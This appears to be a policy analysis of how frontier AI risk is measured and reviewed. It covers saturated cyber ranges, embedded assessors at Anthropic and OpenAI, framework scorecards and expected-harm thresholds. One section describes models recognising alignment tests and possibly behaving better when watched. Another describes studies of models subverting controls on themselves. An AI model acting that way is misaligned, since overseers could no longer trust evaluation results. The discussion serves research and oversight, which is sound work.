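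The Zero Energy cyber range went unbeaten for one round of tests. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had beaten it in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the counts as 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

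The exact interval is 0.74 to 1 for 12 successes in 12 runs and 0.72 to 1 for 11 in 11, so the success rates don't show which model is better. GPT-6.2 Astra did better on time and cost, taking a median of 15.4 hours and $168 to beat the range, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and $429. Testers can still learn something from a saturated test by measuring how cheaply a model passes it, although prices can change for reasons unrelated to ability.

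AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the designers intended. The phrase "completed run" also reflects a scoring choice, because some testers might count an unfinished run as a failure. The result still matters, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same range, but another laboratory that corrected the error or added defenders might get a lower score.

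The security company Irregular also tested GPT-6 Astra, using its own challenges based on real software and hardware, and got a different result from AISI's. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium ones, 39% of the Hard ones and none of the Elite ones. A reader could take AISI's result to mean that the model had reached the top of the scale and Irregular's to mean that it had not, but both evaluators found a large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol.

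Scores also do not fall steadily as Irregular's difficulty labels rise. GPT-6 Astra did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard than on Easy. Difficulty for a human expert may not predict difficulty for a model well, or each group may have too few challenges to tell.

### When models recognise a test

A model can also detect that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Alignment evaluations check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, for example by giving it a chance to deceive them.

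A model that suspects it is being tested may not be sure, and it might behave the same way regardless. But a good score cannot rule out that the model behaves better when it suspects a test. For example, a model might never misbehave when it suspects a test but misbehave half the time when it doesn't. If it suspected a test in 96 of 100 cases, testers would see it misbehave about twice. In real use, if nothing made it suspicious, it would misbehave about 50 times in 100. Several laboratories could repeat the test and all get 2% without detecting the higher rate.

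A model's suspicion that it is being tested is less of a problem for tests of ability. A model that breaks into a simulated network has shown that it can do so, whatever it believed at the time. If it fails, it may have lacked the skill or may not have tried its best, so suspicion weakens evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability much more than evidence that it has one.

The teams in the 2025 exercise recommended realistic tasks and tools, partly to make models less likely to notice a simulation. They also advised recording an agent's reasoning, which can reveal unsafe intentions even when the outcome is harmless. Both measures help, but they add another difference between laboratories. If one laboratory builds a more convincing simulation than another, the same model may behave worse in it, and the laboratories will then disagree even with identical scoring rules.

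### What a common reference would require

Radiation laboratories also depend on agreed procedures, but they can check their instruments against a common reference. For example, a laboratory exposes a dosimeter to caesium-137 at a dose rate traceable to a national standards laboratory, and corrects the instrument if the reading is wrong. National laboratories compare their standards with one another. The IAEA also posts small dosimeters to hospitals, which expose them to what they believe is a specified dose and return them for an independent reading. The IAEA follows up if its reading differs from the hospital's stated dose by more than 5%.

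These checks work because the source is predictable in ways that AI models are not. The output of caesium-137 falls by about 2.3% a year, so a laboratory can calculate what its instrument should read decades from now. Caesium behaves the same whether or not it is being measured, and publishing the procedure does not change the result.

The closest AI equivalent to the caesium source would be a reference model whose weights never changed. Each laboratory would run an agreed test on it and would have to score within a stated margin before testing anything else. The 2024 exercise worked roughly like this, and Singapore's first score on the mathematics test would have fallen outside a margin of two percentage points. An open-weight model is convenient because anyone can keep a copy, which the developer cannot alter or withdraw.

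The reference model would have to be nearly as capable as the models under review. A laboratory that allowed only 2.5 million tokens could have matched the others on the agents tested in 2025 and still badly underestimated Mythos Preview. On AISI's tests, the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones in mid-2026. It would make no sense to release a more dangerous model just to calibrate laboratories, so the laboratories might also need access to a closed model that its developer agreed to keep unchanged.

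Laboratories would also need common tasks. Outsiders can repeat a test only if its tasks are published, but developers may then train on them, deliberately or by accident, and raise their scores without any real gain in ability. Canada's institute favours openness about a test's purpose and methods, while withholding details that could help attackers or spoil the test. Reviewers could do this by having a trusted body hold the tasks and run them for several countries.

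That body would also have to replace tasks as they became too easy for models. To keep the record continuous, it could run the same few models on the old and new tests before retiring the old one. For Zero Energy, it would have had to do this almost immediately. It would need to record the model version, tools, prompts, safeguards, number of runs and scoring rules for each result, along with the curve of performance against token budget.

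A reference model could show that two laboratories run a test in the same way, but not that the test predicts harm outside the laboratory. Similarly, a well-calibrated dosimeter does not show how many cancers a small dose will cause. Laboratories could share a reference model across political divides more easily than most things in this field. American, British and Chinese laboratories could all download identical copies of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, which was the most capable open-weight model that AISI had tested for hacking by mid-2026.

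## Reviewing AI developers on process standards alone

Laboratories may need years to agree on reference models and common tests. In the meantime, governments could send reviewers to check each developer against its own declared standards and against general rules for managing safety. IAEA missions work in a similar way, but their reviewers can cite a detailed international standard for each finding. Reviewers of AI developers would have much less to cite, so each developer would need to put its commitments in writing before they arrive.

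### How a review would run

The developer would first declare the harms its models could cause, the threshold it has set for each, and the tests that show whether a model has reached that threshold. The declaration needs a fixed date, because a developer that can edit its rules during the visit can always comply with them.

Reviewers would first check that the declaration is complete. They could compare it with other developers' declarations, past incidents and any harms that the participating governments want every review to cover. A firm whose model only produces images might reasonably set no threshold for cyberattacks, but a firm that sells a programming agent would have to explain why it had none.

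The team would then ask why the company set the threshold at this level and not a lower one, and what an attacker would still lack if a model scored just below it. The answers should already exist in threat assessments and notes from before the decision, and it is a problem if staff have to write them for the review.

To check whether the company follows its rules, reviewers would choose a recent release themselves and trace it through the records: when staff ran each test, who saw the results, which safeguards the results triggered, and whether those safeguards worked at the time. For example, the policy might require a week of biological tests before any release, while the records show that the company told customers the release date before testing began. Reviewers could identify this problem without an agreed limit on biological risk.

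Someone with no stake in the release, who is free to publish unfavourable results, also needs to repeat the most important tests. And somebody must have the authority to stop a release. Any company can give a safety officer a veto on paper, so reviewers would learn more by asking when the officer last used it, what the company lost as a result, and whether the officer kept the job.

The team would publish its findings with the company's reply and return later to see whether the company had removed the cause of each problem. Nuclear teams return to a plant after 12 to 18 months. An AI developer can release several generations of models in that time, so returning after six months would be more useful. The team would rule only on whether the company had good reasons for thinking a model was safe enough and had acted on them, not on whether the model was safe enough.

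### A trial on Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a good candidate for a trial run because the company publishes long reports on how it applies the policy, and METR, the nonprofit evaluator, has reviewed parts of those reports.

A team would soon notice that the policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, which Anthropic covers only in its separate framework for California. The company could easily respond by adding a threshold or publishing its reason for not having one.

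In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Most of the company's tests of this ability had become too easy, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", which meant a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, the survey would still have produced the most reassuring result possible.

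Five of the 16 initially gave a less reassuring answer. Anthropic asked those five to clarify their answers and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR discovered that one of them had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing response as a no. METR also objected that the company had followed up only with people whose answers implied higher risk, and that the survey's title and wording might have nudged staff towards low estimates. A larger gap in the argument was that AI could greatly speed up research without automating all of it.

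METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It based this on its own tests of the model and on the lack of credible reports of such automation after months of public use. But it judged that the evidence in Anthropic's report was not enough to establish this conclusion, and it recommended a larger survey with neutral wording and an option such as "below 1%". The work took about seven weeks, from early March to late April. METR did not need an acceptance value to grade whether Anthropic had presented its evidence clearly and reasoned well from it, or to state whether it agreed with the conclusion.

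In its next risk report, in August, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen conversations for dangerous requests, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company had not noticed the gap earlier, and it retroactively raised its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though not beyond "low". A reviewer who had sent test requests through the live system might have found the gap months sooner, while one who had only read the policy would have recorded the safeguard as present.

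Independent testing was patchy. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assessed another part of the August report using only Anthropic's own text. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. A review team could credit the company for inviting criticism and still recommend that it give up the veto.

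Anthropic's chief executive shares authority over the final decision with a safety officer but also answers for the company's revenue, so a review team would want to see records of any disagreement between the two. The company's decision in April to keep Claude Mythos Preview from the public is good evidence that it can hold back a valuable product, but doesn't show what would happen if the two disagreed.

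### The process standards already available

Governments, standards bodies and companies have already produced at least five sets of rules that apply to frontier developers, so reviewers would not have to write their standards from scratch.

| Instrument | What the developer does | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Writes a safety framework and reports on each covered model | The European Commission's AI Office | Fines for breaking the AI Act |
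| ISO/IEC 42001 | Runs a management system for AI | A private certification body | Loss of the certificate |
| G7 reporting framework | Answers a public questionnaire | No one verifies the answers | None |
| California's SB 53 | Publishes a framework and follows it | The state attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| White House accord | Sets up a safety team, controls, an audit and a board review | Its own auditor and board | None |

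The EU code is the most demanding. A signatory has to define levels of risk in advance, explain which levels it will accept, and report to the AI Office how it reached its decision on each model. It must also bring in independent evaluators, unless it cannot find qualified ones or the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. The code is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding and allows fines on these developers of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer still chooses the level of risk it will accept. The AI Office can object to a poor justification, but it has no published numerical limit to use in place of the developer's.

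ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, applies to any organisation that builds or uses AI. The organisation sets its own objectives and risk criteria, assigns responsibilities, audits itself and corrects what it finds. An outside certifier checks that this management system exists and works. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate. The standard is useful for checking that people keep records and fix faults, but two certified companies may tolerate very different risks. Ziosi and colleagues write that ISO/IEC 42001 and similar standards mainly address narrow AI systems, built for one kind of task, and largely predate the general-purpose models that worry governments most.

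The G7 framework grew out of a code of conduct that the group agreed on in 2023. It asks developers a common set of questions on matters such as risk assessment, security and incident management. The OECD launched the framework in February 2025 and published the first answers that April. It does not check whether the answers are true, so the framework is very weak as a review. But a visiting team could use a developer's answers as a first draft of the developer's declaration, and it would have several companies' answers to the same questions.

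SB 53 turns some of a developer's promises into legal duties. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, which would help reviewers see when a company had changed its own standards. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state. However, Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation of a developer's own framework remains legally unclear. A court could easily decide whether a company had skipped a promised test, but it would have more trouble deciding whether the company had kept a promise to manage risk "appropriately".

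The newest instrument is an accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed with President Trump in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord originally had no dates. In December the companies agreed that by the end of the month they would form a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to aim for a meeting at which an independent board committee reviews compliance.

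Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The deadlines for hiring an auditor and setting minimum standards for the controls are also in an odd order, since a company can meet both by hiring its auditor a month before it has the standards. Those standards will be internal, so six auditors may well check six companies against six different documents. The accord is still progress for a process review because it requires each company to name people responsible for safety, and a visiting team could ask to interview them.

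### What the assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI measure against

By November 2026 both companies had gone further and agreed to let outside assessors work inside them. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it would give a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that it wanted evaluators with technical expertise and no equity in the company. METR may publish its conclusions without Anthropic's approval, subject to redactions. OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which it describes as pilots in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares three of the arrangements.

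| Assessor and company | Length | What the team examines | What it measures against |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Ongoing | The company's assessments of its own risks | Anthropic's claims and thresholds |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months | Whether models try to undermine controls on themselves or their successors | Four research questions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour | How well those tests capture the behaviour |

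None of the three has an acceptance value that applies to more than one company. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions: whether training rewards models for subverting controls, whether tests can bring out this behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. The answers would be valuable, but a team could answer all four and still have no rule for deciding how much subversion is too much.

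The closest thing to a shared standard covers assessors' working conditions. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its final report will document those conditions under AEF-1, a standard from an association of AI evaluators. Readers need this information because OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for further access and can ask for redactions, and Transluce may not publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally. However, Transluce takes no payment, will report which requests OpenAI refused, and will give the unredacted findings to an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

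METR's work at Anthropic has already shown that an assessor can check a developer against its own threshold. Anthropic treats a doubling of the pace of AI progress as a danger sign. In its public August report, the company acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less confident, with a central estimate just below two and a higher figure considered plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

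This is process review at its best, because an outsider with access to the private figures could tell the public that a company was closer to its own line than its wording suggested. But the public could not check the outsider's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a fair reason here, since the evidence concerned how to do AI research faster, but a visiting team from a rival country could expect even more redactions.

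Critics also doubt that the assessors have enough independence or access. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has few staff, Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and METR has acknowledged strong social ties between some of its employees and people at AI companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors but argues that the scheme gives them less than the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September. Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

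An international team would have weaker social ties to the companies and might find it harder to gain inside access, but the case for such access is strong. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself, such as whether monitoring covers every internal use. Testers who receive only the finished model cannot examine those procedures.

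### Grading the frameworks from outside

Reviewers without access to a company's internal information can still grade what it has published. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues graded twelve developers this way, using 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. One criterion is whether the company states the maximum risk it is willing to accept in each area, even if only by describing a scenario.

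Each company received a score from 0% to 100% on each criterion. A framework scored 0% if it did not mention the matter, 25% if it partly addressed it, 50% if it dealt with it moderately well, and 100% if it was exemplary. Firm promises scored higher than statements that the company "may consider" doing something.

| Group of criteria | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta | Google DeepMind | Median of twelve | Best existing practice on every criterion |
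|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 26% | 32% | 23% | 22% | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation | 21% | 28% | 27% | 21% | 17% | 39% |
| Treatment | 41% | 38% | 20% | 27% | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 49% | 35% | 15% | 12% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 34% | 33% | 21% | 20% | 18% | 54% |

Cohere, a Canadian developer, came last with 8%. Low scores were to be expected, because the benchmark describes what mature industries do after decades of practice. The last column is more useful to a reviewer. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, without inventing anything. The potential gain is largest in governance, where seven companies scored zero on internal audit, although other industries have long known how to do it.

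Copying one another's best practices would help companies least with analysis and evaluation, where even the combined best practice scores only 39%. This category includes setting a tolerance for risk, on which every company scored below 25%. A common measure would help most in this category, where the frameworks are weakest.

Stelling and colleagues accept that reasonable people might disagree about the scores, particularly over the boundary between 25% and 50%. One researcher made the first assessment for three of the groups and another made it for governance. Two more then reviewed everything, and the team revised the scores until disagreements were minimal. This is a sensible way to reach a consensus, but it does not measure how closely different graders would agree. Measuring that would require two teams to grade the same frameworks independently and compare results.

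If all 65 criteria had equal weight, a grader who scored one of them at 50% instead of 25% would raise a company's overall score by about 0.4 points. Three such changes would put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic. Cohere would need about 68 to reach Anthropic's level, which is more than one for every criterion. The actual weights vary, but the difference between the top and bottom scores is far more reliable than the order of companies next to each other in the ranking.

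Graders who choose different evidence can disagree much more. AI Lab Watch, another scorecard, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead. They scored only the promises in each company's framework, while other scorecards also count evidence such as published research and test reports. Stelling and colleagues publish a quotation and a reason for each score, so a company or a rival grader can contest it. They disclose, as a possible conflict of interest, that their organisation, SaferAI, helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

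The biggest limitation is that companies get credit for making a promise even if it is a poor one or they later break it. For example, a company can score well for defining a threshold that it has set far too high. Stelling and colleagues give xAI as an example of a broken promise, because it released Grok 4 without the report on test results that its framework had promised.

### Does regulating management improve results?

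Other industries have tried rules that require planning but not particular results. *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), by the environmental economist Lori Bennear, is the best-known test of such rules. It examines laws in 14 American states that, during the 1990s, required factories to study their use of toxic chemicals and write plans for reducing it. The factories chose their own goals and generally did not have to carry out the plans.

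Bennear followed about 31,000 manufacturing plants and compared changes in states that adopted such laws with changes in states that did not. This comparison removes the effect of nationwide trends, such as cleaner technology. Plants under the planning laws cut their toxic releases by roughly 30% more than the others and were more likely to take steps to prevent pollution. The advantage seemed to last about six years, perhaps because the plants had by then made the cheap improvements.

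This is encouraging for process review, since a law with no acceptance value apparently changed what factories did. But the states that passed such laws may have differed in other ways, such as how strictly they enforced existing rules. The plants also reported their own releases, and only had to report chemicals they used in large enough amounts. In a later study of Massachusetts, Bennear estimated that as much as 40% of the apparent fall in releases might be due to plants that had dropped below the reporting threshold.

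Even so, Bennear could measure the effect because every plant in the country had to report the same chemicals in pounds on the same form. The states shared this measurement even though they had not agreed on a limit. If governments began process reviews of AI developers now, they would have no comparable figure to show whether the reviewed companies became safer.

Aviation has an international audit with a score. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, audits how well governments oversee airlines, airports and air traffic control. Its auditors work through hundreds of standard questions, and the score is the share of applicable questions that a country answers satisfactorily:

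$$\text{Score} = \frac{\text{satisfactory answers}}{\text{applicable questions}} \times 100\%$$

The scores roughly correlate with accident rates. In the early 2010s, for example, Africa had both the lowest average score and the highest accident rate of any region. But poorer countries also tend to have older aircraft and worse runways, so the correlation does not show that better oversight would have prevented the accidents.

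Comparing individual countries is harder because accidents are rare. A country with 50,000 flights a year and a true rate of 3 accidents per million flights would average 0.75 accidents over five years, and would have none 47% of the time. A country twice as dangerous would still have none 22% of the time. Researchers therefore need data from many countries over many years to detect the effect of a better score, and the audits and aircraft change during that time.

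Airlines are a closer comparison. Their trade body, the International Air Transport Association, audits how they manage safety. It reported that audited airlines had 0.92 accidents per million flights in 2024, against 1.70 for the rest. This fits the idea that good management prevents accidents, but many airlines volunteer for the audit, and careful ones are probably more likely to do so. Comparing reviewed and unreviewed AI developers would have the same problem if only the most cautious developers invited reviewers.

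A country can also score highly while a serious hazard remains. South Korea scored nearly 99% in its 2008 ICAO audit, the best result any country had achieved. In December 2024 an airliner overran the runway at South Korea's Muan airport and struck a concrete structure that supported landing equipment. The crash killed 179 of the 181 people on board. The score was old by then, and one crash is weak evidence of a country's overall safety. But the structure was in plain view, and it remained there through years of highly rated oversight.

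### When a developer follows a lax threshold perfectly

The main objection to process review is that a company can pass it and still be dangerous. A developer might promise to restrict any model that can shut down an entire country's power supply without human help. It might test every model carefully, hire independent testers, and give its safety officer a real veto, then release a model that can black out a single city because that model is below the threshold. Reviewers would find that the company had followed all its rules.

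A process review could even reward a developer for having a lax threshold. A competitor with a strict threshold will cross it more often, have more decisions to defend and collect more critical findings. Developers can also move a threshold when it becomes inconvenient. Stelling and colleagues report that a draft of xAI's framework contained specific thresholds, that Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks, and that the final version left the thresholds out. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, which discusses Anthropic's August report, Mowshowitz expects any frontier developer to change or ignore a threshold that a model has technically crossed if the crossing seems harmless, and to act when a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold. If he is right, the written thresholds won't reliably show reviewers how developers will act.

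Another danger is paper compliance, in which staff learn which documents reviewers want and produce them without changing how they work. Reviewers can counter this by spending less time on documents and more on watching people work and testing safeguards, as nuclear reviewers do. This is expensive and requires access that the assessors at OpenAI do not yet have.

Defenders of process review answer that reviewers can challenge the lax threshold by demanding a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. According to Stelling and colleagues, safety cases for AI usually claim that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it has the ability, or that it is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. The developer in the example would have to explain why blacking out one city is acceptable. It would struggle to do so,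 and the reviewers could say this publicly without having their own threshold.

The team could also compare companies' explanations. If one developer restricts models that can break into an ordinary company network and another waits until they can break into a well-defended one, the team can ask the second why the first developer's threshold is wrong. The second may have evidence that criminals can already enter ordinary networks easily without AI. If it has no answer, the stricter threshold starts to look like the normal one. METR tried a version of this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same month.

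Safety cases can become paperwork too. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case was supposed to identify this kind of danger. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for 30 years, and had treated the task as box-ticking. They had left about 40% of the hazards open. A competent outside reader could have spotted those open hazards, so the accident is as much a reason for independent review as it is a reason to distrust documents.

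For AI, the evidence may be too poor for a good argument to exist. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks that outsiders should concentrate on producing and publishing evidence, and that talk of auditing is premature. This is a serious challenge to a review built around safety cases, though it is weaker for cyberattacks, where testers can watch a model break into a network, than for loss of control, where a model may behave well only because it detects signs of a test. Comparing companies' arguments also fails when companies redact their reasons or all make the same convenient assumption.

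Even with better evidence, developers could still disagree about how much risk to accept. Suppose two developers submit excellent safety cases. The first accepts a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 that its models will contribute to an attack that kills thousands of people, and the second accepts 1 in 100,000. Both give honest estimates, and the first argues that faster medical research is worth the extra risk. Reviewers can calculate that if ten companies accepted the first level of risk for ten years, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one attack would be about 9.5%, compared with 0.1% at the second level. They can publish both figures and insist that the first company address them. But the company's process is sound, and technical skill does not entitle visiting experts to decide how much danger other people should accept.

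## Ways to build common measures for AI

To decide how much danger is acceptable, governments must be able to compare the danger from different developers' models. Researchers, companies and diplomats have proposed several ways to make this possible, and nuclear regulators have already tried two of them.

### Translating thresholds into expected harm

Anterola and colleagues put OpenAI's cyber threshold, which is based on ability, and Google DeepMind's, which is based on harm, on one scale by estimating how much extra harm a model would cause each year. They divide cybercrime into ten types of attack. For each type $j$, they multiply the number of attempts $N$ by the chance of success $P$ and the harm per success $h$, with the model and without it, and add up the differences:

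$$\Delta H = \sum_j \left(N_j^{\text{AI}} P_j^{\text{AI}} h_j^{\text{AI}} - N_j^{0} P_j^{0} h_j^{0}\right)$$

They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They assign $80 billion of this to phishing, assuming that criminals make 80 million attempts a year, 10% succeed, and each success costs $10,000. They then assume that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add 16 million attempts, of which 12% would succeed. These added attempts alone would cause $19.2 billion of extra harm. If existing phishers also used the model and reached a 12% success rate, the formula would give $35.2 billion of extra harm in total.

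The estimate for ransomware attacks on large companies is based on an assumed 5,000 extra attempts and $4 million per success. The success rate of 60% comes from AISI's simulated network, The Last Ones, which Mythos Preview took over in six of ten runs. This gives another $12 billion. The total for all ten types is $67.9 billion a year.

Anterola and colleagues then adjust the total for each release condition.

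| Release condition | Extra harm a year | Range if cybercrime costs $100 billion to $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | $135.8 billion | $27.2 billion to $271.6 billion |
| Public access | $67.9 billion | $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | $39.3 billion | $7.9 billion to $78.7 billion |
| Vetted access | $0.32 billion | $0.06 billion to $0.63 billion |
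| Internal use only | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

The reference point is $1 billion, the figure in California's SB 53. To get from $67.9 billion down to $1 billion, a developer would have to cut criminals' exposure to the model to about 1.5% of what public access gives them. That percentage could range from 0.7% to 7%, depending on the true cost of cybercrime. This target is the most useful part of the exercise because it turns "trusted access" into something an auditor can test, by measuring how often impostors pass the identity checks, how often users get around the model's refusals, and how often thieves take over a customer's account.

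The $1 billion figure is only roughly comparable, because California applies it to a single incident, whereas the $67.9 billion is a yearly total made up mostly of small crimes. The hypothetical $2 billion fraud wave falls outside California's definition but would count in full here.

Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that many of the inputs are their own assumptions. They chose the ten baseline figures to add up to $500 billion, and they describe the reductions for each release condition as "uncited author priors". Vetted access looks safe in the table only because of those reductions. If criminals' exposure under vetted access were a little over three times as high as assumed, the harm would exceed $1 billion.

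The ransomware figure is also fragile. They use a 60% chance that an attack succeeds, but when they instead multiply estimates for each phase of an attack, they get 8.4%, a seventh of that. They don't resolve the discrepancy. Using 8.4% for both kinds of attack that they assign 60% would lower the total to about $52 billion.

A more basic problem is that the total barely depends on how dangerous the model is. By the paper's calculation, a model that completed two of ten runs, as GPT-5.5 did, would cause $55.9 billion of extra harm, and one that completed none would still cause $49.9 billion. About three-quarters of the total comes from phishing and other high-volume crime, which the simulated network does not measure. A government that set its acceptance value at $1 billion would therefore have to withhold from the public even models that failed every run. The estimate also assumes that AI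 does not help defenders. If better defences cancelled half the harm from high-volume crime, the total would be $43.1 billion.

The answer would also be hard to check afterwards. An extra $67.9 billion is 14% of a baseline that could be wrong by a factor of two in one direction and five in the other. The uncertainty would hide the increase, much as it hides the cancers caused by small radiation doses.

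Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, found no consensus on the best way to model AI risk. The EU's code of practice requires "state of the art" methods without defining them. Jackson and colleagues describe one approach that sorts risks into bands and records the assumptions behind each, instead of producing a single probability. This approach would suit these figures better because a band would not imply that the estimate of harm is accurate to the nearest $100 million.

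Governments would still have to choose the acceptance value even if risk estimates were perfect. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the head of OpenAI told the council in September that no level of catastrophic AI risk is acceptable. An acceptance value of zero would rule out every model whose estimated risk was above zero, though it is hard to oppose as an aim. Nuclear regulators faced the same difficulty when they assumed that every dose of radiation carries some risk, and they set limits above zero.

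### Why biological risk has no number

Anterola and colleagues tried the same method on biological weapons, counting casualties instead of dollars, and stopped before they reached a total. Cybercrime analysts can correct a bad estimate with breach reports and tests on simulated networks. There is almost no modern record of sophisticated biological attacks, so nobody can observe how often people try, how often they succeed or how many people a success would kill.

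What they could do was set out the structure. An attacker has to get through several stages, from planning to release, and the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage:

$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_k$$

AI helps an attacker most at the stages that depend on information, while other stages depend on materials or practical laboratory skill. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of getting through the information stages and a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through the others. The overall chance is 1 in 2,000, and perfect advice on the information stages would raise it only to 1 in 1,000. But laboratory automation and AI design tools are starting to lower the practical barriers too, so the overall chance could rise further.

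The available tests mostly measure knowledge. On one test of practical virology, the best models scored about 52%, against 22% for human experts. Anthropic ran trials closer to the whole process and found that people working with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as people without it. The ratio was 1.97 for Opus 4.5, just under the warning level of 2 that the company had set in advance. Evaluators then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and the results had no confidence intervals, so both the rise and the fall could be noise. No other laboratory can repeat the trials.

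Anterola and colleagues therefore describe the threshold they would set if the evidence existed. Panels of experts would estimate a range for how much a model helps at each stage, and a computer simulation would combine the ranges. A model would reach the threshold if its help came at the practical stages and at least doubled the chance of success, say, in the 90th percentile of the simulations. A group led by the research organisation FAR.AI is working on such estimates for the EU.

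The resulting number would reflect expert opinion, and nobody could test it against events. A PSA also involves much judgement, but its analysts can count how often pumps and generators fail.

### A minimum threshold for cyberattacks

Governments could skip the conversion into dollars and agree on a single threshold, a test result at which every developer must add safeguards. But the different types of threshold do not yet have universally accepted definitions, according to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of a meeting that included nuclear and aviation representatives.

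For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues propose a rule based on The Last Ones. Testers would choose the software and the number of runs in advance and allow 100 million tokens per run. A model would cross the threshold if the lower end of the confidence interval for its success rate was above zero. The confidence interval is meant to stop one noisy result from deciding the matter.

It does not do that. For one success in $n$ runs, the lower end of the exact 95% interval is

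$$p_L = 1 - 0.975^{1/n}$$

With ten runs this is 0.25%. It stays above zero for any number of runs, so the rule is the same as "at least one success", and a single lucky run triggers it.

A model that completes the attack in a lucky run has shown that it can, so the result is not exactly a false alarm. The rule's more serious fault is that it misses models that succeed only occasionally.

| True success rate | Chance of triggering the rule in 10 runs | In 100 runs |
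|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 20% | 89% | Nearly 100% |

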